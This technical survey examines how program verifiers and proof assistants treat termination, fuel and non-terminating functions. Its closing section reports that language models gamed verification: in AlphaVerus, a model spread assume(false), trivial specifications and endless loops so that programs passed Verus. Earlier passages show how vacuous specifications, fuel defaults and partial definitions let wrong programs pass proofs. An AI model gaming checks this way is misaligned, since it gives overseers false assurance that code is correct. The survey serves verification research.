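In its discussion of postconditions, the same AdaCore documentation describes the termination of recursive routines as "a property that is not verified by GNATprove". This seems to conflict with `Subprogram_Variant`, whose stated purpose is to ensure that such routines terminate. The sentence may predate the feature, but it is still true of a recursive routine whose contract doesn't require a termination proof.

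Frama-C handles calls that Verus does not check. Blanchard (2021), in *[wp] Support decreases clause*, added support for termination measures on recursive functions to WP, the part of Frama-C that carries out proofs. WP compares measures only when functions call each other recursively. For other calls, it checks whether the called function has a `terminates` clause, which gives the condition under which the function must terminate. If a function with a termination obligation calls one without this clause, Frama-C fills in a default and issues a warning that begins "Missing terminates clause on call to" and names the called function. Dafny would reject a program with the corresponding gap, and Verus would give no warning.

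In CBMC, the programmer gives a loop its own termination measure by writing `__CPROVER_decreases` after the loop's guard, next to the invariant, and CBMC checks that the measure decreases. If the loop has a measure but no invariant, CBMC uses the invariant "true", so the measure has to decrease from any state in which the guard holds, including states the program can never reach. A loop without the annotation gets no termination proof of this kind. Since the annotation is inside the function's body, a person who reads only the function's contract can't tell whether it is there. The measure also goes inside the loop in hax, a tool that verifies Rust programs. According to Cryspen's *Macro loop_decreases*, programmers must use the macro to prove that a `while` loop terminates, and must put it right after the loop invariant, or on the first line of the loop if there isn't one.

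The table sets the main options side by side. "Signature" includes the specification, as before.

| Tool | Default for executable code | How to request a proof | How to do without one | Does the choice show in the signature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Proves termination, guessing measures where it can | Automatic, or `decreases` with a measure | `decreases *`, or an attribute for traits from other modules | `decreases *` shows in the method's signature and in those of all its callers. The attributes show only on the trait or class. |
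| Verus | Requires a measure for loops and recursion, and assumes that callees terminate | `decreases` with a measure | `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` | Only above the function, and not even there if the attribute covers the module or crate. Never in callers. |
| Gobra | Proves partial correctness only | `decreases`, with or without a measure | Omit the clause, or assume termination with `decreases _` | Yes for the function itself. Callers don't show that they rely on `decreases _`. |
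| SPARK, from AdaCore | Allows a procedure to run forever if its termination contract does | `Always_Terminates`, with variants for recursion and loops | Omit `Always_Terminates` from a procedure, or limit it with a condition | Yes, in the contract |
| CBMC | Proves no termination from a loop invariant alone | `__CPROVER_decreases` on the loop | Omit the annotation | No, it is in the function's body |

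## What do Lean and other proof assistants prove about functions that may not terminate?

The verifiers in that table can allow endless loops in executable code because they keep it separate from ghost code, which must terminate. Lean doesn't divide functions in this way. It is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool for writing mathematical proofs that a computer checks, and the same function can be compiled into a program and used in theorems. Lean therefore requires an ordinary function to be total, meaning it has a value for every input. A function that may run forever needs a special keyword, and the choice of keyword determines how much anyone can prove about it.

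### Why recursion has to terminate

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a member of that type. The type `Nat` has the members 0, 1, 2 and so on. The type `False` has no members, because a false statement has no proof. If Lean allowed every recursive definition, one line would be enough to supply a member:

```
def anything (u : Unit) : False := anything u
```

`Unit` is a type with a single member, used here as a dummy argument. The call on the right has the type `False`, as the definition requires, so `anything ()` would be a proof of `False`. This is the endless lemma from the first section in another notation. The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* calls this circular reasoning, in which a proposition is true because it is true.

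Recursion can also cause a contradiction when the return type has members. Bradley (2025) asked about this in *Why can't we reason about general recursion?*, a thread on Lean's discussion forum, and Kyle Miller replied with a function `bad` defined by bad(b) = not bad(b). Miller added that equation to Lean as an axiom and proved `False` in a few lines. The value of bad(b) must be true or false, and the equation contradicts both.

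Lean avoids these problems by replacing a definition's recursive calls before the definition reaches the kernel, the small program that makes the final check of every definition and proof. It has two main methods. The first, structural recursion, works when each call is on a piece of the original argument. The manual's example is `countdown`, which returns an empty list for 0, and for n + 1 returns n followed by `countdown n`. Every natural number is either 0 or the successor of a smaller one, so a function can take it apart only finitely many times. The kernel has a built-in operator for this pattern, and Lean rewrites the function to use it.

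Well-founded recursion is for functions whose calls don't follow the structure of an argument. It uses a termination measure, which Lean either finds itself or takes from a `termination_by` clause. The manual uses it to define division by repeated subtraction. A slightly shorter version is:

```
def quotient (x y : Nat) : Nat :=
  if y = 0 ∨ x < y then 0
  else quotient (x - y) y + 1
termination_by x
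```

Hoare's program divided in the same way and ran forever when the divisor was 0. Here the test `y = 0` rules that case out. When the recursive call happens, y is at least 1 and at most x, so x − y is smaller than x. Without the test, y could be 0, x − y would equal x, and the termination proof would fail. The programmer therefore has to choose some answer for division by zero.

The compiler generates code from the recursion as the programmer wrote it, not from the translated version, so every recursive function in Lean has a logical version for proofs and an executable version. The two normally agree after a termination proof, but the keywords for functions that may not terminate can make them differ.

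### Functions marked `partial`

Writing `partial` in front of `def` tells Lean not to look for a termination proof. The manual's example is `nextPrime`, which tests one number after another until it finds a prime. It always stops, because there are infinitely many primes, but proving this in Lean would take some work.

The kernel checks that the types in the function's body fit together and then discards the body. The function becomes an opaque constant, which has a type but no definition the kernel can unfold. People can still prove facts that would hold whatever the function returned. For example, the manual has two functions that build the sentence "The next prime is …" from `nextPrime n` in different ways, and Lean proves that they are equal, but nobody can prove that `nextPrime n` is prime.

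In Lean, one cannot prove even trivial facts about a `partial` function on a single input. Hamelin (2023), in *Unfold partial function*, tried to prove that a function returns 3 when its argument is 3. The function calls itself forever on 2 and returns every other argument unchanged. The proof was impossible because the function was `partial`, so Hamelin decided to give it a step counter instead (recursion fuel, which forces a function to stop). An endless `partial` function in Lean thus usually meets almost no specification, whereas under partial correctness, as in Gobra, an endless routine meets every one.

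Lean requires only that the return type of a `partial` function have at least one member. Without this requirement, one could declare `anything` as `partial` and use it to prove `False`, since a caller needs only its type. If the return type has a member, some total function with the same type as the `partial` one exists, so the kernel can treat the opaque constant as an unknown total function of that type without risking a contradiction.

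### When the return type carries the postcondition

This leaves an exception. A Lean type can package a value with a proof about it, so a programmer can put the whole postcondition into the return type. The following function claims to sort a list:

```
abbrev SortedCopy (xs : List Nat) :=
  { ys : List Nat // ys.Perm xs ∧ ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) }

instance (xs : List Nat) : Nonempty (SortedCopy xs) := ...

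partial def sort (xs : List Nat) : SortedCopy xs := sort xs

theorem sort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).val.Perm xs ∧ (sort xs).val.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  (sort xs).property
```

A member of `SortedCopy xs` is a list `ys` together with a proof that `ys` is a permutation of `xs` and is sorted. The body of `sort` only calls `sort` again on the same list, so the program never returns. The theorem that `sort xs` is a sorted permutation of `xs` can still be proved, using the proof that every member of `SortedCopy xs` contains.

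The example meets every condition that the Lean Language Reference lists for `partial` definitions. Its type is a well-formed function type. The body would have the right type if Lean had recursive definitions, because `sort xs` is a `SortedCopy xs`. The return type has a member, which the author proves in the line beginning with `instance`. The dots stand for a short induction. The empty list is already sorted, and inserting a list's first element into a sorted copy of its tail gives a sorted copy of the whole list.

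That proof is the only real work the trick requires, and it limits what the trick can achieve. The factor routine would need the return type { d : Nat // 1 < d ∧ d < 7 ∧ 7 % d = 0 }. This type has no members, so Lean rejects the definition. An endless loop can therefore meet only satisfiable specifications in Lean, whereas it could meet any specification in a partial-correctness verifier.

For sorting, the author gains little, because the existence proof more or less describes insertion sort. But a value can exist without any program being able to compute it:

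```
partial def halts (p : Program) :
    { b : Bool // b = true ↔ Halts p } := halts p
```

Suppose `Halts p` is the statement that the program p eventually stops. Each p either stops or doesn't, so one of the two truth values is always correct, and classical logic proves that the type of correct answers for p has a member. Lean then accepts `halts` with a proved property that no working program can have, since no program decides the halting problem.

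A common way to check a Lean proof is to run `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on. This would reveal an unfinished proof, but not that `sort` never terminates, because an opaque constant is not an axiom. For `sort_correct`, it lists only standard axioms, as long as the existence proof uses no others. One of these is `Classical.choice`, which picks an unspecified member from any type that has one. Lean uses it here to give the opaque constant a value, but many ordinary theorems also depend on it, so its presence doesn't indicate a problem. A more useful command is `#print opaques`, from the companion library Batteries, which lists the opaque and partial definitions a declaration depends on. Somebody has to read the list, because it also contains harmless items, such as the function that gives a program access to its standard output.

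A reviewer can also keep the postcondition out of the type. If `sort` returns a plain list and a separate theorem states the specification, the `partial` version verifies only if that theorem holds for every function from lists to lists.

### `partial_fixpoint` and the two ways to state a theorem

Lean 4.17, released in March 2025, added the keyword `partial_fixpoint`, which lets people define functions that may not terminate and still use their definitions in proofs. A function marked with it needs no termination proof, and Lean proves its defining equation as a theorem. To avoid the contradiction in `bad`, Lean accepts only definitions for which it can show that some total function satisfies the equation.

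One group consists of functions that return the result of the recursive call unchanged. An example in Lean's documentation is `loop`, defined by loop(x) = loop(x + 1). Any constant function satisfies this equation, so the equation is harmless. Another example is `find`, which returns the least number with a property p. If no number has the property, the equation for `find` doesn't determine the result, which could be 42 or any other number. To prove that the result has property p, one must first prove that some number has it, much like the existence proof for `sort`.

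The other group consists of functions whose return type can express "no result". The simplest such type is `Option Nat`, whose members are `none` and `some y` for each number y. In the logic, the function's value is `none` wherever the program would run forever. Lean's construction amounts to starting with a function that returns `none` everywhere and applying the definition repeatedly, which fills in the values for inputs that need no recursive call, then for those that need one, and so on. The resulting function is the smallest solution of the equation, in the same sense as the weakest precondition for total correctness in the first section.

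The search for a proper factor of 7 now looks like this:

```
def findFactor (d : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if 1 < d ∧ d < 7 ∧ 7 % d = 0 then some d
  else findFactor (d + 1)
partial_fixpoint
```

There are two natural ways to say that it is correct when it starts from 2:

- If `findFactor 2 = some y`, then y is a proper factor of 7.
- There is a y such that `findFactor 2 = some y` and y is a proper factor of 7.

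The "if" version is vacuously true because the program never returns. Lean generates a theorem, `findFactor.partial_correctness`, for proving such statements. The user assumes the property for the recursive call and proves it for the whole body, as in the partial-correctness rule for recursive routines. The "there is" version is false, and Lean can prove that. So the same function passes or fails depending on whether the specification has an "if" or an "and", and a reviewer has to check which.

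Proving that a function's result is correct if it returns is still useful when nobody knows whether the function stops. *Lean's `Part` Monad* defines a function that halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1 until it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture is that the function reaches 1 from every positive whole number. The article doesn't settle the conjecture, but it proves that if the function returns, the result is 1. The theorem also covers 0, from which the function never returns because half of 0 is 0. The article uses `Part` instead of `Option`. `Part` is a type from Lean's mathematical library Mathlib that stores a value together with the condition under which it exists.

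In the thread that Bradley started, a related function counts the steps to 1. At 0, its equation makes the count equal to itself plus 1. If the count had to be a number, this would imply 0 = 1. Here the count can also be `none`, so the equation only implies that it can't be `some` number, and Aaron Liu used the equation to prove that the count is `none`. Running the function on 0 produced a stack overflow.

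### Proving termination afterwards

Someone who defines a function with `partial_fixpoint` can still prove the stronger kind of theorem later. *F91 in Lean* (Breitner, 2025) does this for McCarthy's 91 function, which calls itself on the result of its own recursive call. Well-founded recursion is awkward here because the termination proof depends on what the inner call returns, but Lean requires that proof before the function is defined. Including the needed fact about the result in the return type avoids this problem, but Breitner warns that doing so can be hard or tedious for larger functions.

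With `partial_fixpoint`, the definition comes first. Written out in steps, it is:

```
def f91 (n : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if n ≤ 100 then do
    let inner ← f91 (n + 11)
    f91 inner
  else some (n - 10)
partial_fixpoint
```

The `do` block passes the result of the inner call to the outer one, or gives `none` if there is no result. Breitner then proves that `f91 n` is `some 91` for every n up to 100.

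The proof splits into the same cases as in the first section, but it gets the results of the recursive calls by using the theorem being proved. Each such use is for a number larger than n and no larger than 100, so the proof isn't circular. Lean finds a termination measure for the proof automatically. A termination argument is still needed, but it is now part of a theorem about the finished function rather than part of the definition.

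Together with the easy case above 100, this shows that `f91` always returns `some` value. Breitner then uses that theorem to define a version that returns a plain number.

### When the proof and the program disagree

A theorem that a function returns a `some` value rules out non-termination for `f91`. It doesn't do so for every Lean program, because the logic represents an endless computation as the value `none`. In a proof, other code can use that value, although no running program can detect it.

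A reasonable specification for a search might be "return a proper factor of 7, or `none` if there isn't one." `findFactor 2` provably satisfies it, because its value in the logic is `none`, which is the right answer since 7 is prime. But the program runs forever and never returns `none` or anything else. An endless search can satisfy the specification because `none` in the logic can mean either that the program returned `none` or that it never terminated. This happens even though the specification isn't vacuous and has no "if it returns" condition.

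Another function can also branch on the result:

```
def hangingSort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat :=
  match findFactor 2 with
  | none   => xs.mergeSort
  | some _ => []
```

Lean can prove that `hangingSort` returns a sorted permutation of every list, since `findFactor 2` equals `none` and `mergeSort` is a correct sorting function. When the program runs, it never finishes evaluating `findFactor 2`. Keeping postconditions out of return types doesn't prevent this problem, because `hangingSort` already returns a plain list and has a separate correctness theorem.

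Lean prevents a `partial_fixpoint` function from branching on the result of its own recursive call. In the manual's example, Lean rejects a harmless function that searches a list and uses `match` on the recursive result, but accepts a version that only adds 1 to the result if there is one. The restriction ensures that the function's defining equation has a solution, but it doesn't apply to other functions that use the finished definition.

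*Using `partial_fixpoint`* (Dorais, 2025) gives an example that looks less contrived. A function `test` uses `find` to look for a number with property p, then checks whether the result has it. In the logic, `test` is true exactly when such a number exists, even though there are infinitely many numbers to check. Dorais uses `test` to define the minimum value of a function f by searching for the first i such that no j has f(j) < f(i). One can prove that this minimum is 0 when f is always 0. But the program doesn't halt for any f, because when it reaches an i where f is smallest, it searches forever for a smaller value.

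James Gallicchio replied that compiled Lean is intended to have only partial correctness with respect to the logic, so a function that is total in a theorem may still run forever when compiled. Dorais noted that `#print opaques` shows what `find` depends on. To conclude that a Lean program stops, one has to check that everything it calls either doesn't rely on `partial` or `partial_fixpoint`, or has a separate argument for termination.

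A programmer can also use Lean's `implemented_by` attribute to make the compiler replace a function with another one, while theorems still refer to the original. People use this to substitute faster code, but Lean does not require a proof that the replacement does the same thing, so the replacement could loop forever.

### While loops in Lean

Lean translates `while` loops into a recursive function. For a long time this function was `partial`, which made loops opaque in proofs. In November 2025, *Verifying while loops (with mvcgen)* (Bentkamp, 2025) pointed out that this prevented anyone from proving anything about them. That February, *open `Lean.Loop` / `repeat` and `while` notation to proofs* (Arnez, 2025) had already proposed fixing this by giving the loop an equation under which it runs its body once and then either stops or starts again from the new state.

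Lean 4.31, released in June 2026, made this possible. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.31.0* (2026), existing loops now go through a function called `whileM`, which has such an equation. The release also added theorems for `mvcgen`, a Lean tool that reduces a claim about an imperative program to smaller statements to prove. To verify a loop with these theorems, the user supplies an invariant and a termination measure, whereas in Gobra and CBMC an invariant is enough for a partial-correctness proof.

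At first the measure had to be a natural number. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September, describes a more general version for the successor tool, `vcgen`, in which a measure can be a lexicographic pair such as (i, j) or can depend on the program's state. The same release has experimental contracts with the familiar words `requires` and `ensures`. One example uses the postcondition

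```
ensures | none => False | some v => 2 * v ≤ n
```

which says that the result must not be `none`, and that if it is `some v` then twice v is at most n. Replacing `False` with `True` would give the "if it returns" version.

The exception for return types still applies. In Lean's *Init.While*, `whileM` itself takes no measure and requires only that its result type has a member. A loop that never stops can therefore have the type `SortedCopy xs`, and its result has the proved property even if no one uses the loop theorems.

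### Aeneas and Rust programs

Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean functions, and people then verify the programs by proving theorems about those functions. `Option` isn't enough to represent the results, because a Rust function can fail, for example by reading past the end of an array, as well as run forever. In *reasoning about the outcome of `partial_fixpoint`* (Protzenko, 2025), Son Ho, who co-wrote Aeneas, gives the type it uses instead. A result is `ok x` if the function returns x, `fail` if it fails, and `div` if it diverges, meaning that it never returns.

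If failure and divergence have separate values, a specification can allow one and forbid the other. Ho's test case reads a sequence of coin flips at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on until it finds heads. Ho proved a principle for showing that the result has some property unless it is `div`. If heads appear only at odd positions, the search never ends, so any theorem of this form is vacuous. A theorem that the result equals `ok x` for some x with the desired property rules out both failure and divergence.

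Ordinary Rust code cannot test whether a call will diverge, so a faithful translation contains nothing like the `match` in `hangingSort`. A theorem that an Aeneas translation returns `ok` is therefore better evidence of termination than a theorem that arbitrary Lean code returns `some`. This evidence depends on the translation being correct, because the Rust compiler, not Lean, produces the program that runs.

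### Unchecked recursion in Rocq, Agda and Idris

Rocq (formerly Coq), Agda and Idris also check termination, and each lets the programmer override the check when it is too weak to recognise that a function stops. Unlike Lean's `partial`, these overrides don't require the return type to have a member. All three therefore make false provable, with essentially the definition of `anything` from the start of this section:

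| Tool | Override | Endless proof of false | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq | `Unset Guard Checking` | `Fixpoint anything (n : nat) : False := anything n.` | `Print Assumptions` reports that the function is assumed to be guarded |
| Agda | The `TERMINATING` pragma | `anything : ⊥` with the definition `anything = anything` | The `--safe` option rejects the pragma |
| Idris | `assert_total` | `anything : () -> Void` with the definition `anything u = assert_total (anything u)` | Search the source code for `assert_total` |

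`False`, `⊥` and `Void` are the three languages' names for a type with no members. Rocq's guard check tests whether recursive calls are on smaller pieces of an argument.

As with the endless lemma in the first section, the result can be a program that returns promptly with a wrong answer. Idris also accepts endless functions without `assert_total` if the programmer doesn't declare them total, but a function declared total can rely on them only with `assert_total`.

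Lean's closest equivalent is `unsafe`, which permits any recursion, even when the return type has no members. But according to the Lean Language Reference, only other `unsafe` definitions may refer to an `unsafe` one, and a theorem can't be `unsafe`, so no proof can use it. None of Lean's three keywords for functions that may not terminate (`partial`, `partial_fixpoint` and `unsafe`) makes false provable.

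Making a function opaque is not enough to prevent a proof of false. Agda has a milder pragma, `NON_TERMINATING`, which stops the type checker from unfolding a function, much as Lean refuses to unfold a `partial` one. But Agda does not check whether `⊥` has a member, so it still accepts `anything` under this pragma and can still prove false.

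## What do fuel settings guarantee?

Lean will also accept a function that might otherwise run forever, without any special keyword, if the programmer adds a counter that decreases with each recursive call and stops the function at zero. Programmers call this counter fuel. Verus, Dafny and the verification language F* use the same word for a setting that limits how many times the verifier may expand a recursive definition during a proof. To distinguish the two, the counter can be called recursion fuel and the setting unfolding fuel. Running out of unfolding fuel only makes a proof fail, but running out of recursion fuel changes a program's result and can make a theorem about the program vacuous.

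### A search that gives up

This Lean function looks for a factor of n, starting from d:

```
def search (n d fuel : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  match fuel with
  | 0     => none
  | k + 1 => if n % d = 0 then some d else search n (d + 1) k
```

Calling `search n 2 fuel` tries 2, 3, 4 and so on, using one unit of fuel per attempt. Lean accepts the definition as structurally recursive because `fuel` decreases with each recursive call.

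| n | Fuel 5 | Fuel 6 | Fuel 96 | Any larger amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | `none` | `some 7` | `some 7` | `some 7` |
| 97 | `none` | `none` | `some 97` | `some 97` |
| 1 | `none` | `none` | `none` | `none` |

The smallest factor of 91 above 1 is 7, the sixth number the search tries. Since 97 is prime, the search has to reach 97. For 1, the search would never end without the counter, because no number from 2 upwards divides 1. *Clocked Definitions in HOL* (2018), which calls the counter a clock, notes that a computation runs forever exactly when it times out for every initial value of the clock. A single `none` therefore doesn't tell the caller whether more fuel would have helped.

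A natural correctness theorem for the search is that if `search n 2 fuel = some v`, then v is at least 2 and divides n. The proof is by induction on the fuel. With no fuel, the result is `none`, so there is nothing to prove. With k + 1 units, either d divides n and the function returns d, or the result comes from a call with k units, which the induction hypothesis covers.

But these two functions satisfy the same specification:

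```
def alwaysNone (n : Nat) : Option Nat := none

def emptyTank (n : Nat) : Option Nat := search n 2 0
```

Neither function ever returns `some v`, so the theorem is vacuous for both, just as a partial-correctness proof is vacuous for an endless loop. Unlike the loop, these functions stop, and a single test that expects a factor would expose them. A function with some fuel but not enough is harder to catch. If a caller always passes 1,000 units of fuel, the search gives the right answer for every n from 2 to 1,008 and first fails at 1,009, which is prime.

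Theorems about programming languages often have this form too. *Big-Stop Semantics* (2025) describes the typical safety theorem for an interpreter with fuel: for any amount of fuel, a well-typed program produces either a value of the right type or a time-out. An interpreter that always timed out would satisfy it. The theorem is still informative for a sensible interpreter because it covers every amount of fuel, and so shows that nothing goes wrong in any finite part of a run, even if the run never ends.

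### Proving that the fuel is enough

The most direct repair is to prove that a stated amount of fuel suffices for every valid input. For the search, n − 1 units are enough whenever n is at least 2. The proof needs a slightly more general claim, that `search n d fuel` finds a factor whenever 2 ≤ d ≤ n and d + fuel > n. These conditions can't both hold with no fuel, so the function always has enough to try d. If d doesn't divide n, then d is less than n, so d + 1 is at most n. The next call has one less unit of fuel and a d that is one larger, so d + fuel is unchanged and the claim applies again.

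The argument works because n + 1 − d falls at each call and the fuel never drops below it. That quantity is a termination measure, so termination is still proved, only in a later theorem, as with `f91`. A caller can pass n − 1 as fuel and never get `none` for a valid input.

For an interpreter, the fuel bound has to come from the program it runs. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) builds such a bound by following the structure of the program f, and proves that f finishes on any input x when given at least that much fuel.

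When there is no convenient bound on the fuel a program needs, two weaker theorems can together replace it. The first is that more fuel never changes an answer, and the second is that some amount of fuel produces one. Allen (2026), in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, proves both for a small language for calculations with physical units. The language has no recursion, and every program that passes its type checker terminates. But Lean requires a termination proof when the interpreter is defined, and Allen could prove termination only afterward, so the interpreter takes fuel.

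Neither theorem is enough alone. `alwaysNone` satisfies the first because it never returns an answer that more fuel could change. If only the second held, a program might return an answer with 5 units and a different one, or none, with 8. If both hold, a caller can try 1, 2, 4, 8 units and so on, and will eventually get the answer.

The theorems don't specify how much fuel that takes, and the amount can depend on how the program is written. One of Allen's examples needs no fuel when it refers to its inputs directly, but needs one unit of fuel when it takes them as function arguments. The interpreter returns the same failure when fuel runs out and when a unit check fails. This is harmless for well-typed programs, because Allen proves that their unit checks never fail. For other programs, a failure doesn't show whether more fuel would help.

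The same technique helps inside longer proofs. *Auto formalisation of Goedel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (2026) runs a recursion with surplus fuel because no tight bound is known in advance, and proves that the surplus does not change the value it extracts.

Some programs have no sufficient amount of fuel, and then the theorems have to say so. *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions* (2018) defines an interpreter in Lean for a language that can express every computable function. No computable bound can exist for it, since running each program for that long would decide the halting problem. The paper instead requires that the interpreter return `none` at every amount of fuel if the program never stops, and the right answer at some amount if it does. It also makes the interpreter monotone, meaning that extra fuel preserves answers.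 (Lean's `partial_fixpoint` can avoid the counter, as it does for the evaluator in *Record Types Everywhere* (2026).)

For some random generators, no finite amount of fuel is always enough. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026) discusses a generator of natural numbers that stops at each step with probability ½. It eventually stops with probability 1, but with k units of fuel it has about a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of running out. With fuel, theorems about the distribution of a generator's results again need a condition. For example, a generator might be uniform only given that it returns `some`. The paper also lists practical drawbacks of fuel, such as having to choose an amount and having to handle the failure in every caller.

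### When exhaustion looks like an answer

A result of `none` at least can't be mistaken for an answer. *ImpCEvalFun*, a chapter of the program-proof textbook *Software Foundations*, first defines an interpreter that returns an ordinary program state when the counter reaches zero. Nobody can tell from that result whether the program finished, so the chapter then changes the return type to an option.

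Suppose the factor search returns n when it runs out of fuel, on the assumption that a number with no factor found so far is probably prime. Its return type is now `Nat`, and the correctness theorem no longer needs an "if": for every n from 2 upwards and every amount of fuel, the result is at least 2 and divides n. Lean can prove this because n divides itself. But with 5 units of fuel the function returns 91 for 91, so a program that tests for primes by checking whether the smallest factor is n will wrongly classify 91 as prime. With no fuel, it would classify every number from 2 upwards as prime.

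The specification is at fault, because it doesn't say that the factor must be the smallest. If it did, the proof would fail until the programmer supplied enough fuel. So whether an ordinary default value is safe depends on whether the specification rules out every wrong answer. Incomplete specifications occur in practice. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) shows a Lean specification for convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers. The specification fixes only the length of the result, so a function that ran out of fuel and filled the remaining places with zeros would satisfy it.

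Requiring that a result exists does not help either. CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems in Lean, states correctness as "there is a result that equals the function's output and meets the specification". *WybeCoder* (2026) notes that the existence part is trivial for any total Lean function, because the function's output serves as the result. A function with fuel is always total, so the existence of a result is no evidence that the function finished its work.

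One of CLEVER's own reference programs returned a default in this way. It used Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess, to find a root of a polynomial, and when it ran out of fuel it returned its latest guess. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that Claude Code found a polynomial, x³ − 2x + 2, on which the guesses can alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 1, so neither guess is close to a root, and no amount of fuel would help. Claude Code replaced Newton's method with repeated halving of an interval that contains a root, and made the fuel grow with the size of the coefficients.

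### Fuel in code from language models

Sosso and colleagues also found fuel problems in programs that models wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote implementations for CLEVER and then tried to prove them correct. It reported seven faults in them, across five problems, and three were fixed amounts of fuel that couldn't cover every input. The paper's examples of this fault are 200 steps of Newton's method, 64 checks for powers and 1,000 Collatz steps. The last is too small for 2¹⁰⁰¹, which takes 1,001 halvings to reach 1. The proof attempts exposed all three faults because the specifications cover arbitrarily large inputs.

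Fuel is more common in a larger collection from *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to write Lean solutions to LeetCode problems. Of 3,667 implementations that passed all their tests, a second model acting as judge rejected 270 because a fuel argument might hide non-termination on untested inputs. The pipeline stopped requiring the judge's approval after two retries, and 89 problems kept an implementation that the judge had objected to for this reason.

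The objection is only a suspicion, though. Nine of the 89 problems belong to a test set for which Wang and colleagues later proved every implementation correct, and in all nine the fuel was sufficient for every valid input. The sample is small, and the other 80 problems had no such proof. But the result is plausible, because LeetCode problems limit the size of their inputs, often to lists of at most 100,000 elements, so a fixed amount of fuel can be enough.

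There appears to be no published case of generated code that passed a proof because its fuel ran out. The CLEVER programs failed their proofs, and the AuXSpec programs had passed only tests when the judge objected. The specifications may partly explain this. The always-`none` trick works only if the specification permits `none`. In the published examples from both projects, functions return plain values that must be correct for every valid input, so a function that runs out of fuel cannot easily meet the specification.

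### Unfolding fuel

Automated provers have a different problem with recursion. Verus' standard example is a function `triangle`, which returns 0 for 0 and n + triangle(n − 1) otherwise. To prove something about it, the solver replaces a call with the function's definition. That definition contains another call, so the solver could keep replacing calls forever. Verus therefore limits the depth of these replacements.

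At the default limit of 1, the solver can prove that triangle(0) = 0 but not that triangle(10) = 55. The directive `reveal_with_fuel(triangle, 11)` lets it expand all the calls from triangle(10) down to triangle(0), and the proof succeeds. The programmer can also keep the default and assert the values of triangle(0) through triangle(10) in order, since each assertion then needs only one expansion and the previous value.

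Verus' *Lexicographic decreases clauses* does the same for the Ackermann function:

```
proof fn test_ackermann() {
    reveal_with_fuel(ackermann, 9);
    assert(ackermann(2, 3) == 9);
}
```

The fuel and the answer are both 9 by coincidence. Computing the value by hand takes 44 calls, but fuel limits how deeply expansions are nested, not their total number. Verus proves separately that `ackermann` terminates, by checking the clause `decreases m, n` on the function's definition, whatever fuel the test uses. Since `ackermann` is a specification function, it never runs.

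The same independence holds for code that does run. Verus' *Recursive exec and proof functions, proofs by induction* has an executable function that computes triangular numbers recursively, with the precondition that triangle(n) is below 2³². On input 10 it performs ten additions, and with one unit of fuel Verus proves that none of them overflows. Expanding the definition once shows that triangle(n) = n + triangle(n − 1), so triangle(n − 1) is also below 2³² and the recursive call meets its precondition. This reasoning covers every n.

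Raising the fuel can't make a false statement provable. According to Verus' *reveal, reveal_with_fuel, hide*, the solver expands a function using an axiom that f(x) equals its definition for every x. More fuel lets it use more instances of this equation. If the equation is true, so is everything that follows from it, so no amount of fuel will prove that triangle(10) = 56. The equation is safe to use because Verus has already rejected functions such as `bogus`, for which a single expansion would prove `false`.

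F* works much the same way. F*'s *Structure of this book* describes fuel as a way to limit the solver's expansion of recursive functions and inductive types (types built up in stages, such as lists). F*'s *Pragmas* lists separate options for the two, `max_fuel` and `max_ifuel`, and each also has an initial value.

Fuel settings are easy to confuse with recursion fuel because a verifier may implement its limit as a counter argument. When Dafny translates a program for the prover, it adds a counter argument to every function, and each expansion lowers the counter by one. By default, Dafny allows two expansions in an assertion it has to prove and one when it later assumes that assertion. The attribute `{:fuel foo,1,2}` sets those two numbers for a function `foo`. This counter exists only in the proof. When it reaches zero, the function keeps its value rather than returning `none` or another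 substitute, but the solver has no further equation for working out that value.

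## Have language models used endless loops to pass verification?

Language models have used endless loops to pass verification in at least two published projects. In each, a model wrote programs for Verus, and a pipeline used the programs that Verus accepted to teach the model. Both projects began while Verus still accepted executable loops without a termination measure. Neither reports how many endless loops it found, and only one gives an example.

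### A trick that spreads by example

In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) wanted a model to write Rust code verified with Verus, but there was very little such code to learn from. Dafny is older and has more verified code, so they had Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, translate 562 Dafny programs from the DafnyBench collection into Verus. The model produced 256 candidates for each program, and a search procedure tried to repair the failures using Verus' error messages. Successful translations joined a pool of examples for the next round's prompts. The model's weights never changed, so any improvement came from better examples in its prompts.

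Bad examples can spread in the same way. Verus accepts the statement `assume(false)`, which makes any program pass. Developers use it temporarily while debugging proofs. Verus also can't check whether a translated specification has the same meaning as the Dafny original. AlphaVerus therefore had three filters. A set of rules searched the text for known tricks. A language model compared the new specification with the old one. Finally, an "exploit model" tried to satisfy the new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If it succeeded, the pipeline discarded the translation.

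To see what the filters contributed, Aggarwal and colleagues removed them and ran the pipeline on 100 DafnyBench programs. The model appeared to translate a large fraction of them, but mainly because it had learned to write `assume(false)`. At first only one program contained the statement, but soon every program did, and the number of correct translations levelled off. After the researchers fixed this, the model found other tricks, which a figure caption lists as trivial specifications and "rare debug statements such as allowing infinite loops".

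The paper mentions endless loops only in that caption, and gives no code or count. The wording is also puzzling, because Verus didn't require a measure for executable loops at the time, so a program needed no special statement to "allow" an endless one. The caption probably means that the model wrote endless loops, but it could refer to a Verus feature that the paper doesn't name.

The trick could have spread without the model planning it. If the trial used the paper's usual settings, each round produced 25,600 candidates. A trick that appears by chance in one in 10,000 candidates would then appear two or three times per round. If Verus accepts one of those candidates, that candidate becomes an example for later prompts, so the trick is no longer rare.

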